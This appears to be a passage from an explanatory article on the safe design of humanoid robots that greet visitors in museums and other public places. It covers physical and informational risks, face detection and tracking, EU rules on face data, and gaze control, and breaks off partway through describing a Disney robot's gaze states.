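# Safe design of socially interactive humanoid robots in public places

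## What a socially interactive humanoid is and how it can harm people

A socially interactive humanoid is a robot with a human-like head and torso that responds to people by gaze, movement, speech or display. Museums, libraries, tourist offices and shows use such robots to greet visitors, answer questions and draw attention. Unlike a chatbot on a phone, the robot has a physical body in the same space as the people it deals with. The body helps it attract a visitor's attention from across a hall, but it also means the robot can hit someone or film their face from a metre away.

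By late 2026 people could meet these machines in ordinary places. In October the planetarium in Copenhagen took in two humanoids, each about 182 cm tall and 70 kg, which were due to talk and shake hands with guests three times a day at weekends, according to B.T.'s *Menneskelignende robotter flytter ind* (2026). In December a humanoid walked down a packed Fifth Avenue in New York, according to the AFP report *Humanoid AI robot seeks to win over skeptical New Yorkers* in Digital Journal (2026). Several of the more detailed field studies used only a robot head on a desk or plinth. A head alone is a borderline case under the definition, but it finds a face, turns and talks much as a full torso would, and the way people treat it is relevant to the larger robots too.

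### One visit from start to finish

In the summer of 2024, a robot called Mira answered questions near the entrance of the Deutsches Museum Bonn, which specialises in artificial intelligence. Mira was a Furhat, a commercial robot head that projects an animated face onto a mask. *When to Say "Hi"* (Schiffmann, Struth and colleagues, 2025) describes how a visit went.

Visitors came to a marked-off area with a poster about data protection and a red buzzer, which they pressed to consent to video and audio recording, as Schiffmann, Jeschke and Richert explain in *Classification of User Satisfaction in HRI with Social Signals in the Wild* (2025). Until then the robot stayed idle and showed a blue light, and it prompted anyone it detected who had skipped the buzzer. Once a visitor had agreed and stepped in, the cameras had to find them. Face detection, which means detecting that a face is present,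 could fail at this stage because the camera in the robot's head did not reliably catch very tall or very short people. The robot might then end the conversation early. A wide-angle camera at the side checked whether anybody was standing in the area.

Next the robot turns, which a Furhat head does with two internal motors. A different head, Kim, points its eyes at the closest face in its camera image whenever it is answering or waiting for a question. In a crowd, this simple rule could easily lead Kim to look at a bystander, a person near the robot who has not chosen to use it and has had no training. *A Case Study on the Acceptance of a Humanoid Robotic Head* (Heisler, Randecker and Becker-Asano, 2026) reports on trials of Kim in three public buildings in Stuttgart.

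The robot, Mira, either greeted visitors or waited for them to speak, at random, because the researchers wanted to learn who opens a conversation. Visitors did so in 59 percent of the meetings analysed. A green light meant that the robot was listening, and a red light meant that it was processing or speaking. Software transcribed the visitor's speech and looked for a match among prepared answers. If it found none, it passed the question to Llama 3, a language model running on the museum project's own hardware, with an instruction to reply in no more than two sentences. A synthetic voice spoke the reply, and a 10-inch tablet in the robot's housing showed the transcript.

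After that the visitor may read the tablet, ask something else, touch the robot or walk off. In Stuttgart the median conversation lasted five minutes by the visitors' own estimate, and ten of the 49 people who filled in a questionnaire complained about slow answers. People also do things that nobody planned for. *Observations of atypical users from a pilot deployment* (Blair, Gregory and Foster, 2025) describes how visitors behaved around a Furhat robot head during three days in a large British church. Some read the information sign and left without speaking to the robot. Some stood and stared while it talked to them. Many, adults as well as children, touched its face. The observer stepped in only once, when a visitor tried to roll the head.

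### Harm, hazard and risk

Harm can arise at any of these steps, and there are four kinds. The obvious kind is contact and falls. A turning head or arm can strike someone or trap a finger, the robot can topple, or a visitor can trip over its equipment.

Wrong or missing information is a less visible harm. The Stuttgart team gave Kim the relevant laws for its days at the city's building authority, and a visitor who acts on a wrong answer there could lose money. A wrong answer about the way out during an alarm could do much more harm. When the camera loses a very short visitor, who may well be a child or a wheelchair user, that visitor gets no answer.

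Misplaced trust and distress are another group of harms. Engineers call it overtrust when someone relies on a robot more than its performance justifies, as when a parent assumes that a robot will stop for a toddler because its eyes move. Distress can be as mild as wanting to get away. Five of the 49 respondents in Stuttgart called Kim uncanny, but this probably understates the reaction, since people put off by the head had little reason to stay and fill in a form.

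The last group of harms comes from the misuse of face data. The Bonn researchers turned each video frame into 1,682 numbers, 1,404 of them from the face, to teach a program to predict when a visitor was about to speak. They had consent and a research purpose, but an operator with neither could use similar footage to track people from one visit to the next. *Responsible Personalisation* (2026) warns that even brief encounters with public-facing robots can leave persistent identifiers or profiles behind. Blair and his colleagues avoided much of this problem in the church by recording no video and processing all sensor data on the spot.

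Other papers group these risks differently. The policy paper *Embodied AI* (2025), for instance, divides them into physical, informational and social risks, and counts privacy as informational. For an operator, it is more practical to treat wrong answers and face data as separate risks, because fixing wrong answers takes better text and protecting face data means storing fewer images.

Safety engineers distinguish between hazard and risk. The IEC, which writes international electrical standards, defines a hazard as a "potential source of harm" and risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity (Electropedia, 2013). In the church, visitors who wanted a better photograph of the building stepped inside the cordon, where the robot's power supplies and cables lay. A cable on the floor is a hazard. Suppose that ten people a day step over it and one crossing in a thousand ends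 in a fall, which means one fall every hundred days. A fall may bruise a healthy adult but break an eighty-year-old's hip, so the same cable carries more risk in a place with many elderly visitors. Taping it down lowers the probability of a fall. Running the robot on a battery removes the cable hazard but introduces the hazards of the battery.

ISO 12100, the international standard on risk assessment for machinery, defines harm as "physical injury or damage to health", as quoted in Warren Forensics' *The Concepts of Hazard, Risk, and Harm in Machine Safeguarding* (2022). A wrong answer or stored facial data rarely meets that definition. In June 2026 IEEE, the international engineers' association, approved a project for a *Recommended Practice for Safety and Trust in Relationships in Human-Robot Interaction* (2026), which is to cover emotional dependency and the habit of attributing human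 qualities to robots. It applies to robots that people deal with repeatedly in homes, families and schools. Neither the ISO definition nor the IEEE project covers a museum visitor who is left with a false idea of a robot after a five-minute conversation with it.

### The IEEE report and three kinds of body

IEEE had already studied humanoids in general. Its Robotics and Automation Society launched a one-year Humanoid Study Group in mid-2024, according to ANSI's *IEEE Announces Study Group to Focus on Humanoid Robots Standards Needs* (2024). Aaron Prather of ASTM International, an organisation that writes technical standards, chaired the group. It published its findings in September 2025, as Oitzman reported in *IEEE study group publishes framework for humanoid standards* (2025). The findings are not binding, and Prather calls the document a roadmap for later standards work in *The Future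 of Humanoid Standards*.

Prather, Keller et al. (2025) tried to define "humanoid" but gave up, and *A Pathway Study for Future Humanoid Standards* leaves the term undefined. Requiring any feature, such as two legs or a head, would exclude robots that people plainly regard as humanoid, while a definition broad enough to include them all would not separate humanoids from other robots. Prather and Keller's team recommends classifying every robot by what it can do and where it works, and sketches scales for doing so.

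One scale grades a robot's capability for human interaction from 0 to 4. A level 0 robot has none. A level 1 robot interacts with people only through a separate device, such as a handheld control unit. A level 2 robot has lights, speakers or a screen that send signals one way, and a level 3 robot has a camera, microphone or touchscreen that allows a two-way exchange. Level 4 requires "an active head, human-friendly hands, and/or other features" for two-way physical interaction. The levels are deliberately based on what the hardware makes possible, regardless of software. A small desktop head with a moving neck is therefore at level 4, as is a 70 kg robot that shakes hands. Level 4 means that people can interact physically with the robot, but it does not measure how badly the robot could hurt them.

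That depends far more on what holds the robot up, which the authors grade on a separate mobility scale. Three body types matter for robots in public places.

| Body | Mobility level | If the power fails | Main physical hazards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head, bust or torso fixed to a base | 0 | The body stays where it is | Moving head or arms; pinch points; a loose stand; cables |
| Torso on a statically stable wheeled base | 1 | The robot stops and stays upright | The hazards of a fixed torso, plus driving into people and tipping over |
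| Two-legged robot | 3 | The robot may collapse | Moving limbs, walking into people, and falling on them |

A fixed robot can only hurt people within its reach, so the operator controls much of the risk by choosing where to put it. Plinths need as much thought as the robot, since couples in the church leaned on the one that held the microphone.

A wheeled robot can carry its hazards to visitors. UL Standards & Engagement's *How Standards are Making Robots Safe for Public and Commercial Spaces* explains that UL 3300, a North American safety standard for communication and information robots, classifies these robots by height and mass and sets speed limits and obstacle-detection requirements for each class. A wheeled robot is statically stable when its centre of mass always lies above the area between its points of support. Some wheeled robots lack this stability and balance by motor control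 instead. These belong at mobility level 2, and for safety purposes they are more like walking robots than statically stable wheeled ones.

A two-legged robot needs active balance, so it stays up only while its motors and control software keep working. Braking all joints and cutting the power is a conventional safe state for a robot arm bolted to the floor, but Prather and Keller point out that a humanoid with every joint locked may still topple. An emergency stop can therefore cause a fall. Such a fall is serious because of the robot's size. The study group collected data on more than 160 humanoid models, and the average one stands 163 cm tall and weighs 66 kg.

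### Visitors are not factory workers

Most robot safety practice was developed for people who work with the machine every day. These workers are adults who get instructions, may wear safety shoes or goggles, and can be disciplined by their employer for climbing a fence. Visitors get no instructions or protective gear, and no employer can discipline them. Blair and colleagues observed that people in the church did not know how to deal with a robot; some mistook the microphone for a button and tapped it or picked it up. Visitors may also be of any age. China Daily's *Robots wow travelers over weeklong holiday* (2026) reports that robots at a theme park in South China answered children's questions about marine animals during the October holiday. With their heads and fingers unprotected, visitors are free to hug the robot, push it, or back into it while taking a photograph. UL 3300 requires designers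 to allow for foreseeable misuse and for vulnerable people who act in unexpected ways. Another of the IEEE scales puts trained humans at level 2, untrained humans at level 3, and vulnerable groups such as children and the elderly at level 4. A museum that admits families has to plan for level 4 from its first day, even if most of its guests are adults.

### How the IEEE group rates reception work and crowds

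Prather and Keller also list the leading risks for nine uses of humanoids. For customer service and reception, they put overtrust first, followed by privacy and data use, and call physical safety "manageable". For security and monitoring in public, they put physical safety in crowds first, followed by the ethics of surveillance and cyberattacks, and they rate the barriers to this use among the highest of the nine. These lists are based on expert judgement, not accident figures, but the contrast is plausible because a patrolling robot moves among people who never chose to approach it, while a receptionist robot deals with one or two people who have come to ask something.

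The table rates uses, though, without accounting for the robot's body. "Manageable" makes sense for a reception robot with a torso fixed behind a desk or on a slow, stable base. But a few pages earlier, the same document warns that a two-legged machine of 60 kg or more may collapse and trap anything underneath, including toddlers and elderly people. It calls for an accepted safety standard before such robots work around the public or untrained people. The rating is consistent with that warning only if the reception robot cannot fall on anyone. The job description alone is not enough to judge the risk. At Copenhagen's planetarium, greeting guests looks like reception work, but a handshake puts a visitor within arm's length of a 70 kg robot. An operator who replaces a fixed or wheeled receptionist with a walking one has changed the leading hazard and needs a new risk assessment, even if the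 desk, the visitors and the questions stay the same.

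## Finding and following a face

Any robot has to find a visitor before it can turn to them. Its software repeatedly takes a camera image, looks for faces, matches them to the faces in the previous image, works out the direction of each one and picks a person to attend to. When a step fails, the robot looks at the wrong spot or ignores someone. That may be rude, but it is harmless as long as nothing else on the robot depends on the face tracking.

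### From an image to a box

A face detector usually fits a rectangle around each face in an image. Many older robots used the Haar cascade, which scans the image for simple patterns of light and dark. *Facial Expression Recognition System Using DNN Accelerator with Multi-threading on FPGA* (2025) compares the cascade with a small neural network on a reprogrammable chip, using 205 photographs that include side views and difficult lighting. The network took 42 milliseconds per image, compared with 798 for the cascade, and had an average precision of 0.917, compared with 0.531. Average precision runs from 0 to 1 and falls when a detector misses faces or reports faces that are not there.

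Neural networks have now largely taken over. Common ones are MTCNN, RetinaFace, SCRFD and the YOLO family, and many robot builders use MediaPipe, a free Google library that also helps to estimate which way a head is pointing. Researchers compare detectors on WIDER FACE, a collection of 32,203 photographs with 393,703 faces at three levels of difficulty. The hard faces tend to be tiny, blurred, turned away or half hidden. Kim and Jung (2026), in *Weave Mamba Fusion*, list these results, as average precision in percent:

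| Detector | Size (million parameters) | Easy faces | Hard faces |
|---|---|---|---|
| MTCNN | 0.12 | 85.1 | 60.7 |
| RetinaFace, small version | 0.44 | 91.4 | 82.5 |
| WeaveFace | 0.34 | 94.3 | 87.1 |
| SCRFD-10GF | 3.86 | 95.9 | 90.8 |
| TinaFace | 37.98 | 97.0 | 93.4 |

WeaveFace, Kim and Jung's own detector, is small enough to suit the modest computer inside a robot. It takes 23.3 milliseconds to process a 640 × 480 image in a single pass on a graphics processor. However, Kim and Jung measured its accuracy by running it on each photograph at several sizes and merging the results, so a robot with time for only one pass will probably miss more faces than the table indicates.

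### Linking one image to the next

A detector processes each image separately, so a tracker has to link detections of the same face from one image to the next. SORT, a widely used method from 2016, predicts where each known box should be in the new image and pairs it with a detected box that overlaps the prediction well. DeepSORT adds a numerical description of each person's appearance, which helps the tracker find someone again after another visitor has walked in front of them.

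A simple tracker stores a direction and a speed for each face and uses them to predict where the face will be in the next image. Suppose a face was at 10 degrees, moving at 20 degrees per second, and images arrive every 0.1 seconds. The predicted direction is 10 + 20 × 0.1 = 12 degrees. If the detector then finds the face at 13 degrees, the tracker moves its estimate part of the way, say by half the 1-degree error to 12.5 degrees, and raises the speed slightly, say to 21 degrees per second. Correcting by the full error would make the head twitch with every small detector mistake, and correcting by a tenth would make it lag behind the face. A Kalman filter, the usual choice, recalculates the fraction of the error to correct at every step, based on how uncertain the prediction and the measurement are.

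If the detector misses a face in one image, the tracker can use the face's predicted position for a few more images. When two people cross paths, the tracker may mistake one for the other, and the robot's gaze then follows the wrong person.

### From pixels to an angle

The head needs a direction in degrees, and the detector supplies a position in pixels. The conversion is

θ = arctan((u − c) / f)

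where u is the image column at the centre of the face, c is the column at which the camera looks straight ahead, and f is the focal length in pixels. A camera 640 pixels wide with a 60-degree field of view has f = 320 / tan 30° ≈ 554. A face at column 480 therefore lies arctan(160 / 554) ≈ 16 degrees to one side. The same formula with rows in place of columns gives the angle up or down. Wide-angle lenses bend the picture near its edges, so the software has to correct for that first.

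The result is the face's angle from the camera, and the neck may need to turn by a different angle. If the camera is in the moving head, the software must add the direction the head was facing when the camera took the image. If the head is turning at 60 degrees per second and the image is 0.1 seconds old, adding the head's current direction instead would put the target 6 degrees off. A camera beside the robot, like the wide-angle one in Bonn, causes another error. If it stands 30 cm to one side, its angle to a person 1 m in front of the robot differs by about 17 degrees from the angle the robot needs. At 3 m the difference is only about 6 degrees.

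One remedy is to move the head in small steps. *Multi-face emotion detection for effective Human-Robot Interaction* (2025) describes software for Tiago++, a humanoid on wheels, that uses MediaPipe to find a face and sends the head small changes of yaw (left or right) and pitch (up or down). The software then uses each new image to correct the error left by the last step. With a depth camera, which measures distance at each pixel, software can calculate the neck angles more directly. In *CLIO*, Chen, Kawmali and colleagues (2025) describe a museum guide robot that shows animated eyes on a screen. Its software locates a visitor by comparing a stored floor map with a live one, points the head there at an assumed face height of 1.6 m, and looks for a face. When it finds one, it calculates both neck angles from the face's position in three dimensions. The loop runs about ten times a second, with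 a Kalman filter to steady the head.

### Choosing one person among several

*Whom to Respond To?* (Zhu, Miyoshi and Okafuji, 2025) reports that groups in shopping malls talk to robots more often than single visitors do. The robot therefore needs a rule for whom to look at. The easiest rule is to look at the closest face, as the head in Stuttgart did. Without a depth camera, the software has to judge distance from the size of the box around each face, which makes a child seem farther away than an adult at the same distance. If a child's face is a fifth smaller than an adult's, a child at 1 m produces the same size box as an adult at 1.25 m. The robot would then look at an adult standing 20 cm behind the child instead of at the child.

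Movement is a useful second cue, and the tracker already measures speed. Someone who walks up to the robot and slows down probably wants something, while someone who crosses the hall at a steady pace probably doesn't.

Speech seems the most natural cue, but it takes the most work because the software has to match lip movements to sound. *Ensembling Synchronisation-based and Face-Voice Association Paradigms for Robust Active Speaker Detection* (2025) lists hidden faces, motion blur and overlapping voices as the main obstacles in first-person recordings, and all three also occur when a robot uses its head camera in a busy foyer. Even a correct match shows only that somebody is talking. *Talking to Me or Someone Else?* (2026) treats whether they are talking to the camera's wearer as a separate problem.

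Zhu and his colleagues measured how hard that problem is for a robot. They filmed 60 videos, containing 1,111 utterances, of pairs of people talking with Sota, a robot about a metre tall operated by a hidden or remote person. Then they tested ways of deciding whether the robot should answer, and whom. A fixed rule based on where the speaker was looking got 59.5 percent of the decisions right, and their own model, which combines the video with a transcript, got 66.2 percent. When a speaker looked at one party and addressed another, the rule was right 30 percent of the time and the model 60 percent. GPT-4o, a general-purpose AI model from 2024, scored 58.2 percent and took 5.9 seconds per decision. Newer models may well judge better, but a wait of several seconds would still disrupt the conversation.

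A system that makes one wrong decision in three with only two people present is poorly suited to a busy entrance hall. The buzzer in Bonn avoided much of the guesswork because pressing it showed who wanted to talk. A marked spot on the floor can do much the same.

Once the robot has picked someone, it must judge whether they are paying attention. In *Hybrid Attention Estimation Pipeline for Adaptive HRI Using an Expressive Robotic Head*, Moraes, Rodríguez and colleagues (2026) tested a robot head in 40 trials with ten people. The robot ran MediaPipe on a small onboard computer and counted a person as attentive when their head pointed roughly at it. It found the person and started talking in every trial, taking an average of 1.7 seconds to detect them and 8.6 seconds to begin speaking. In the ten trials where participants deliberately looked away, the robot paused every time and resumed in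 nine. It also paused in three of ten trials with no planned distraction. The researchers suggest that these people may have briefly looked away spontaneously, and that the robot's time thresholds need work.

### Why a passer-by gets ahead of the robot

All these steps take time, and the direction from the robot's head to a nearby person can change quickly. If someone walks past at a normal pace of 1.4 m/s and is 1 m away at the nearest point, their direction changes there at speed divided by distance, or 1.4 / 1 = 1.4 radians per second (about 80 degrees per second). If the robot acts on information that is 0.2 seconds old, its gaze is about 16 degrees behind. The person has moved 28 cm in that time, so the robot is looking at where they were, and perhaps at the next person in the queue. At a distance of 3 m, the direction changes at only 27 degrees per second and the lag falls to about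 5 degrees.

Recent systems fall on both sides of that 0.2-second delay. *VividFace* (2026) describes a humanoid that copies a person's facial expressions with a mean delay of 34 milliseconds, which would leave it less than 3 degrees behind the walker. That figure covers preparing the image, computing the command and sending it, on a desktop computer with a powerful graphics card. The camera's exposure and the motors would add to it. *Social Humanoid* (Maluleke, Ni and colleagues, 2026) reports a median of 308 milliseconds from camera image to robot command for a walking humanoid that hugs people and poses for photographs. That delay would leave the robot about 23 degrees behind, but its software reconstructs the person's whole body and generates a matching movement, which is far more than tracking a face requires.

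The filter can make up for most of the lag by aiming at where it predicts the person will be 0.2 seconds later. This works while they keep walking, but if they stop suddenly, the robot overshoots by the same 28 cm and has to swing back. It is often better to ignore anyone who crosses the view faster than, say, 40 degrees per second, since people moving that fast rarely want to talk and may not want a robot to follow them with its head.

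### The child below the picture

A camera at adult eye height has a blind zone in front of it. Suppose the camera is level, 1.5 m above the floor, and its view extends 25 degrees below the horizontal. At distance x, the lowest visible point is 1.5 − x × tan 25° metres above the floor. At 0.5 m that is about 1.27 m, so a child 1.1 m tall is out of view. The top of the child's head is visible only beyond about 0.86 m, and the whole face, with the chin perhaps 0.9 m above the floor, only beyond about 1.3 m. A child who walks up to the robot therefore disappears from view just before they can touch it.

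Tilting the camera down cuts off the faces of taller visitors. If the lens also sees 25 degrees upwards and the operator tilts it down by 15 degrees, the picture at 0.5 m runs from 1.08 m to 1.59 m. It then shows only a little of the child's hair and little more than the chin of an adult who is 1.8 m tall. The head camera in Bonn had similar trouble at both extremes. A second camera with the same lens, level at a height of 0.9 m, would cover heights from 0.67 m to 1.13 m and see the child's whole face. CLIO's assumed face height of 1.6 m needs the same check, because a child or a wheelchair user may be below the picture when the head first turns to them.

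### When the detector misses a face or invents one

Some failures depend on what the visitor is doing or wearing. A face in profile hides one eye. Many detectors learn five landmarks (the eyes, the tip of the nose and the corners of the mouth), and a surgical mask covers three of them. In a crowd, heads overlap. Kim and Jung show crowded photographs in which an older, small detector missed some faces and marked faces where there were none.

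The building can also cause detection errors. When visitors enter through a glass door on a sunny day, the camera adjusts to the bright background and their faces look dark, so the detector may miss them. Posters and portraits cause the opposite error because they contain the facial pattern that the detector looks for, so a museum robot may greet a painting. CLIO's method offers some protection because its software first looks for something on the floor that is missing from the stored map, which rules out pictures on walls. A depth camera can also show that a face is flat.

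Detectors also work better for some people than for others. *WIDER-FAIR* (Moussi, Ronval and colleagues, 2026) labelled 16,256 WIDER FACE images by perceived ethnicity and sex, left out images with extremely small, blurred or hidden faces, and made the test images equally difficult for each group. Trained without Asian faces or without Indian faces, a YOLOv5 detector found about 86 percent of Black people's faces and between 89 and 92 percent of everyone else's. Training it without Black faces lowered the rate for Black people to 83.5 percent. One person did all the labelling, so the exact figures are somewhat uncertain, but four earlier studies cited in the paper also found that detectors tended to do worse on people with darker skin.

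A gap of a few percentage points can matter even for a robot that gets ten chances a second to detect a face, because its misses are not independent. If they were, a detector with a 14 percent miss rate would miss the same face five times in a row only about once in 20,000 attempts. But a visitor who is hard to see in one image is standing in the same light, at the same angle, in the next one, so the robot may ignore that person for the whole visit.

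There is less evidence on children. *InfantFace* (2026) reports that three general detectors scored between 0.54 and 0.85 on images of newborns in clinics, against 0.98 to 1.00 on WIDER FACE. These scores suggest that age can affect detection, but a newborn in a hospital cot looks too different from a five-year-old in a museum for them to serve as estimates for young visitors. Scores also depend heavily on the test images. MTCNN gets 0.98 on WIDER FACE in this comparison but 61 percent on the hard faces in Kim and Jung's list. An operator will learn more from an afternoon of trials at the actual entrance, with people of different ages, heights and skin tones, than from either score.

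### Guiding attention, not preventing contact

These failures are tolerable while the tracker only controls where the robot looks, but they would be dangerous if it also controlled whether an arm may move. The software cannot distinguish a missed face from an empty room, and the people it misses include those at greatest risk, such as the child in the blind zone. Even a perfect face detector would not detect a visitor posing for a photograph with their back to the robot, or a hand reaching in from the side. Preventing contact requires protective sensors with a proven failure rate.

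The robot can still reasonably slow an arm when the tracker finds a face nearby, but it must never speed the arm up because the tracker finds none. Under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amends the EU's AI Act, an AI system fulfils a safety function if its provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to health and safety. Systems meant solely for convenience or user assistance do not. A maker that relied on face tracking to keep people from harm could therefore turn a convenience feature into a safety component and come under stricter duties.

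### What the robot has to remember

Detection, recognition and emotion inference all start with the same camera image, but they need very different data afterwards.

| Function | What the software has to keep | For how long |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | The position of each box | Until the next image |
| Tracking | Position, speed and a temporary number; sometimes a description of appearance | Seconds |
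| Recognition | A numerical template of every known face, with a name or visitor number | Until the operator deletes it |
| Emotion inference | Measurements of the face, plus the guess if the robot acts on it | From one image to the length of a conversation |

A template is a list of numbers that comes out similar for two pictures of the same person. Moussi and colleagues used a recognition model that turns each face into 128 numbers. These lists take up almost no space, so a robot could keep thousands of visitors on file without anyone noticing. The appearance descriptions in DeepSORT are a milder form of template. They are harmless if the software deletes them after a few seconds, but they could link one visit to the next if it stores them.

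Software can infer a visitor's emotions without knowing who the visitor is. It measures features such as the position of the mouth and eyebrows and guesses whether the visitor is happy or annoyed. The guess can be wrong, and the visitor may prefer to keep their feelings private.

### The rules on face data in the EU

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) treats data about someone's body or behaviour as biometric when technical processing makes it possible to identify that person uniquely. A face recognition template meets this definition, but an ordinary video image usually does not. The GDPR forbids using biometric data to identify people unless an exception applies, such as explicit consent. This is a serious obstacle for a robot meant to greet regular visitors by name. To find one member who has consented, it has to compute a template for every face in view, including those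 of bystanders who have not. Scanning a face only after its owner steps up and presses a button solves most of the problem, and using a membership card instead solves all of it.

Detecting a face without identifying the person is easier to justify, but the GDPR still applies when people in the picture are identifiable. Collecting and erasing data both count as processing, so the operator needs a legal basis and a notice even if the robot deletes every image immediately.

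The AI Act regulates the inference of emotions as well. It covers systems that infer emotions or intentions from biometric data, and its definition of biometric data, unlike the GDPR's, does not require that the data can identify anyone. An anonymous guess at a visitor's mood is therefore enough. Three dates matter:

- Since 2 February 2025 the Act has banned emotion recognition in workplaces and education, except for medical or safety reasons.
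- Since 2 August 2026 an operator that uses it elsewhere has had to inform everyone exposed to it. The European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act* gives maximum fines of 15 million euros or 3 percent of worldwide turnover. The grace period to December 2026 covers only the marking of AI-generated content.
- From 2 December 2027 the rules for high-risk systems will apply to any emotion recognition that the Act does not ban. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a law firm's summary, explains that the original date was 2 August 2026 and that the amending regulation of July 2026 postponed it.

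Until December 2027, a museum may use emotion recognition on visitors without meeting the high-risk requirements, but it must tell them and comply with the GDPR. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) are not binding, but they show how regulators are likely to interpret the duty to tell visitors. People must receive the notice no later than when the system first captures them, and children have the same right to it as adults. For a room where cameras sort visitors into age groups, the Commission gives the example of a visible notice at every possible entrance. A sign on the robot's plinth would be too late for someone the camera has already captured from across the hall. The Commission also stresses that giving notice does not make the use lawful.

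A reception robot that reads visitors' moods probably has the receptionist in view as well, and reading the receptionist's mood falls under the workplace ban. School classes raise a similar question about education. The word "intentions" also matters, because the Bonn program that predicts when a visitor is about to speak comes close to inferring one. An operator who wants such a feature should take legal advice before the robot goes on show. Guessing a visitor's age so that the robot can use simpler words for children counts as biometric categorisation, which also requires a notice, even though SRD Rechtsanwälte's *High-Risk AI under the EU AI Act*, another law firm's guide, places age classification for advertising outside the high-risk category.

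### Processing on the robot and deleting early

The simplest way to protect face data is to process it on the robot, as the team in the British church did. Computing power is no longer much of an obstacle, since Moraes and colleagues ran face tracking and a small model that describes images in words on one onboard computer. Social Humanoid does most of its computing on other machines. That may be necessary for a whole-body response, but each additional machine lengthens the path between camera and motor and is another place where images can remain.

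The robot needs a definite rule for deleting face data. A sensible default is to keep each image in working memory only until the next one replaces it, delete the track a few seconds after the person leaves, and store only counts, such as visitors per hour. The rule also has to cover copies that engineers forget, including crash reports, debugging recordings and anything the manufacturer can download for remote support.

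An operator who deletes everything will have no pictures of what happened if a visitor complains that the robot struck them. The operator can answer most questions about an incident from a log of times, motor commands, distances and lost tracks, which shows no faces. The log is still personal data if security cameras in the same hall can show who was there. Deletion also makes it impossible to find out from past visits whether the robot overlooks people with darker skin. The July 2026 regulation allows operators, exceptionally and where strictly necessary, to process sensitive data to detect and correct such bias. In most museums, the operator could find out by holding a test day with consenting volunteers, without storing the faces of ordinary visitors.

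## Turning the head and torso towards a person

The gaze controller is the software that chooses whom the robot looks at and, once the tracker has supplied a direction, turns its eyes, head and torso. It can usually point the robot's gaze at the same face in several ways. Turning the eyes moves nothing outside the robot's face, but turning the torso also swings both arms through the space where visitors stand.

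### Eyes first, torso last

Designers usually copy how people divide a turn between their eyes, head and torso. *The Eye-Head Mover Spectrum* (Hu, Sidenmark et al., 2026) summarises decades of research on this. For sideways gaze shifts below 20 degrees, people move almost only their eyes. At about 30 degrees the head contributes a third of the movement, and its share grows with larger shifts. The torso normally stays still up to about 50 degrees. The eyes can also rotate about 50 degrees, but people rarely hold them more than 30 degrees off centre.

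These angles are starting values because people and situations vary. *Human Gaze and Head Rotation during Navigation, Exploration and Object Manipulation* (2024), which studied people in spaces they shared with robots, also found that the eyes did most of the turning in gaze shifts of 20 to 50 degrees and that the head's share rose strongly above 70 degrees. For small shifts, however, the head did nearly half of the turning, especially while people walked.

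The eyes also start earlier than the head, by about a third of a second in webcam recordings of six people (Hu, Lyu and colleagues, 2026, *Eye, Robot*). While the head catches up, the eyes turn the opposite way in their sockets to stay on the target. *Multimodal Gaze Stabilization of a Humanoid Robot based on Reafferences* (2017) reproduces this reflex in a robot by setting the eyes' velocity to −k times the head's velocity, with k close to 1. A gyroscope in the head measures the head's velocity, so the eyes can compensate without waiting for the camera.

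If a visitor speaks from 70 degrees to the robot's left, its eyes jump 30 degrees in about a tenth of a second. The head starts a moment later, and when it has turned 40 degrees the robot's gaze is on the visitor. The head continues to 55 degrees while the eyes rotate back to 15. If the visitor stays for a few seconds, the torso follows slowly and the neck turns back at the same rate, which keeps the face pointing at the visitor. In *Gaze Stabilization for Humanoid Robots* (2014), a humanoid's torso turned at 20 degrees per second while its head kept the camera image steady. Using the neck as well as the eyes improved image stabilization by 24.4 percent on average.

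### A control law for the neck

The simplest useful rule makes the commanded speed proportional to the remaining angle:

ω = k × e, but never more than ω_max

Here e is the angle still to turn, k is a constant called the gain, and ω_max is the speed cap. A second limit restricts how fast ω may change, so the head does not start or stop with a jerk.

For example, with a gain of 2 per second, a cap of 60 degrees per second and an acceleration limit of 200 degrees per second squared, the rule gives 80 degrees per second for a 40-degree turn, so the cap applies. The head reaches 60 degrees per second after 0.3 seconds, having turned 9 degrees. Once 30 degrees remain, the speed falls in proportion to the remaining angle, to 40 degrees per second at 20 degrees and 4 at 2 degrees. The head comes within 2 degrees of the target after about 1.7 seconds.

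If the head's commanded speed is its angular error multiplied by a gain, the head lags behind a moving person by the person's angular speed divided by that gain. Someone strolling past at 0.5 m/s, 2 m away, moves at about 14 degrees per second as seen from the robot, so with a gain of 2 per second the head stays about 7 degrees behind. Adding the tracker's estimate of the person's angular speed to the command removes most of this lag.

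A higher gain would also shorten the lag, but it makes the head tremble. If the tracker's estimate wobbles by 1 degree from image to image, the command wobbles by 2 degrees per second at a gain of 2 and by 10 at a gain of 10. If the software doesn't account for how far the head has turned since the camera took the image, a delay of 0.2 seconds and a gain above about 8 will make the head swing back and forth more and more widely. A dead zone, in which the neck ignores errors below, say, 2 degrees, is a simple way to prevent small trembling. At a distance of 1 m, 2 degrees is 3.5 cm, which the eyes can easily correct by turning.

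A robot's eyes need two kinds of movement. To look at a new target, they jump quickly, and the software plans the whole jump in advance without correcting it on the way. To follow a moving person who is already in view, they move smoothly, and the software corrects the movement with every camera image. It is better not to move the neck in jumps, because a sudden head movement at close range can startle people and has little benefit once the eyes are on the target.

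### Disney's distracted reader

*Realistic and Interactive Robot Gaze* (Pan, Choi and colleagues, 2020) describes a Disney system that both chooses where a robot looks and controls the movement. The robot is a mechanical bust that plays an old man reading a book while passers-by keep distracting him. The gaze software uses nine of its 19 joint movements: three in the neck and two each for the eyes, eyelids and eyebrows. A depth camera on the chest covers 105 degrees horizontally and locates each person's eyes, nose and hands. Because the camera stays still, quick head and eye movements do not blur its image.

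The software gives every person a curiosity score. Leaving out the adjustable weights, it is

score = habituation × closeness × (raised hands + hand speed + head speed + closeness)

Closeness shrinks exponentially with distance, at a rate that Pan's team left adjustable. If closeness falls by a factor of 2.7 per metre, someone waving 3 m away scores less than a seventh as much as someone waving the same way 1 m away.

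Habituation is a number between 0 and 1 that falls while the robot looks at a person and recovers when it looks elsewhere. It stops one visitor from monopolising the robot. If it falls by 0.1 per second, a waving child whose score starts at 0.8 will, after about four seconds, drop below a quieter visitor whose score stays at 0.5.

The score decides which of four states the bust is in:

- Read is the default, in which the bust looks down at its book.
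- Glance starts when a score passes a lower threshold. The eyes go to the person and the head turns part of the way, further for a higher score.
- Engage starts at a higher threshold and turns both eyes and head to the person. It lasts for a minimum time, and ends only when the score has also dropped.
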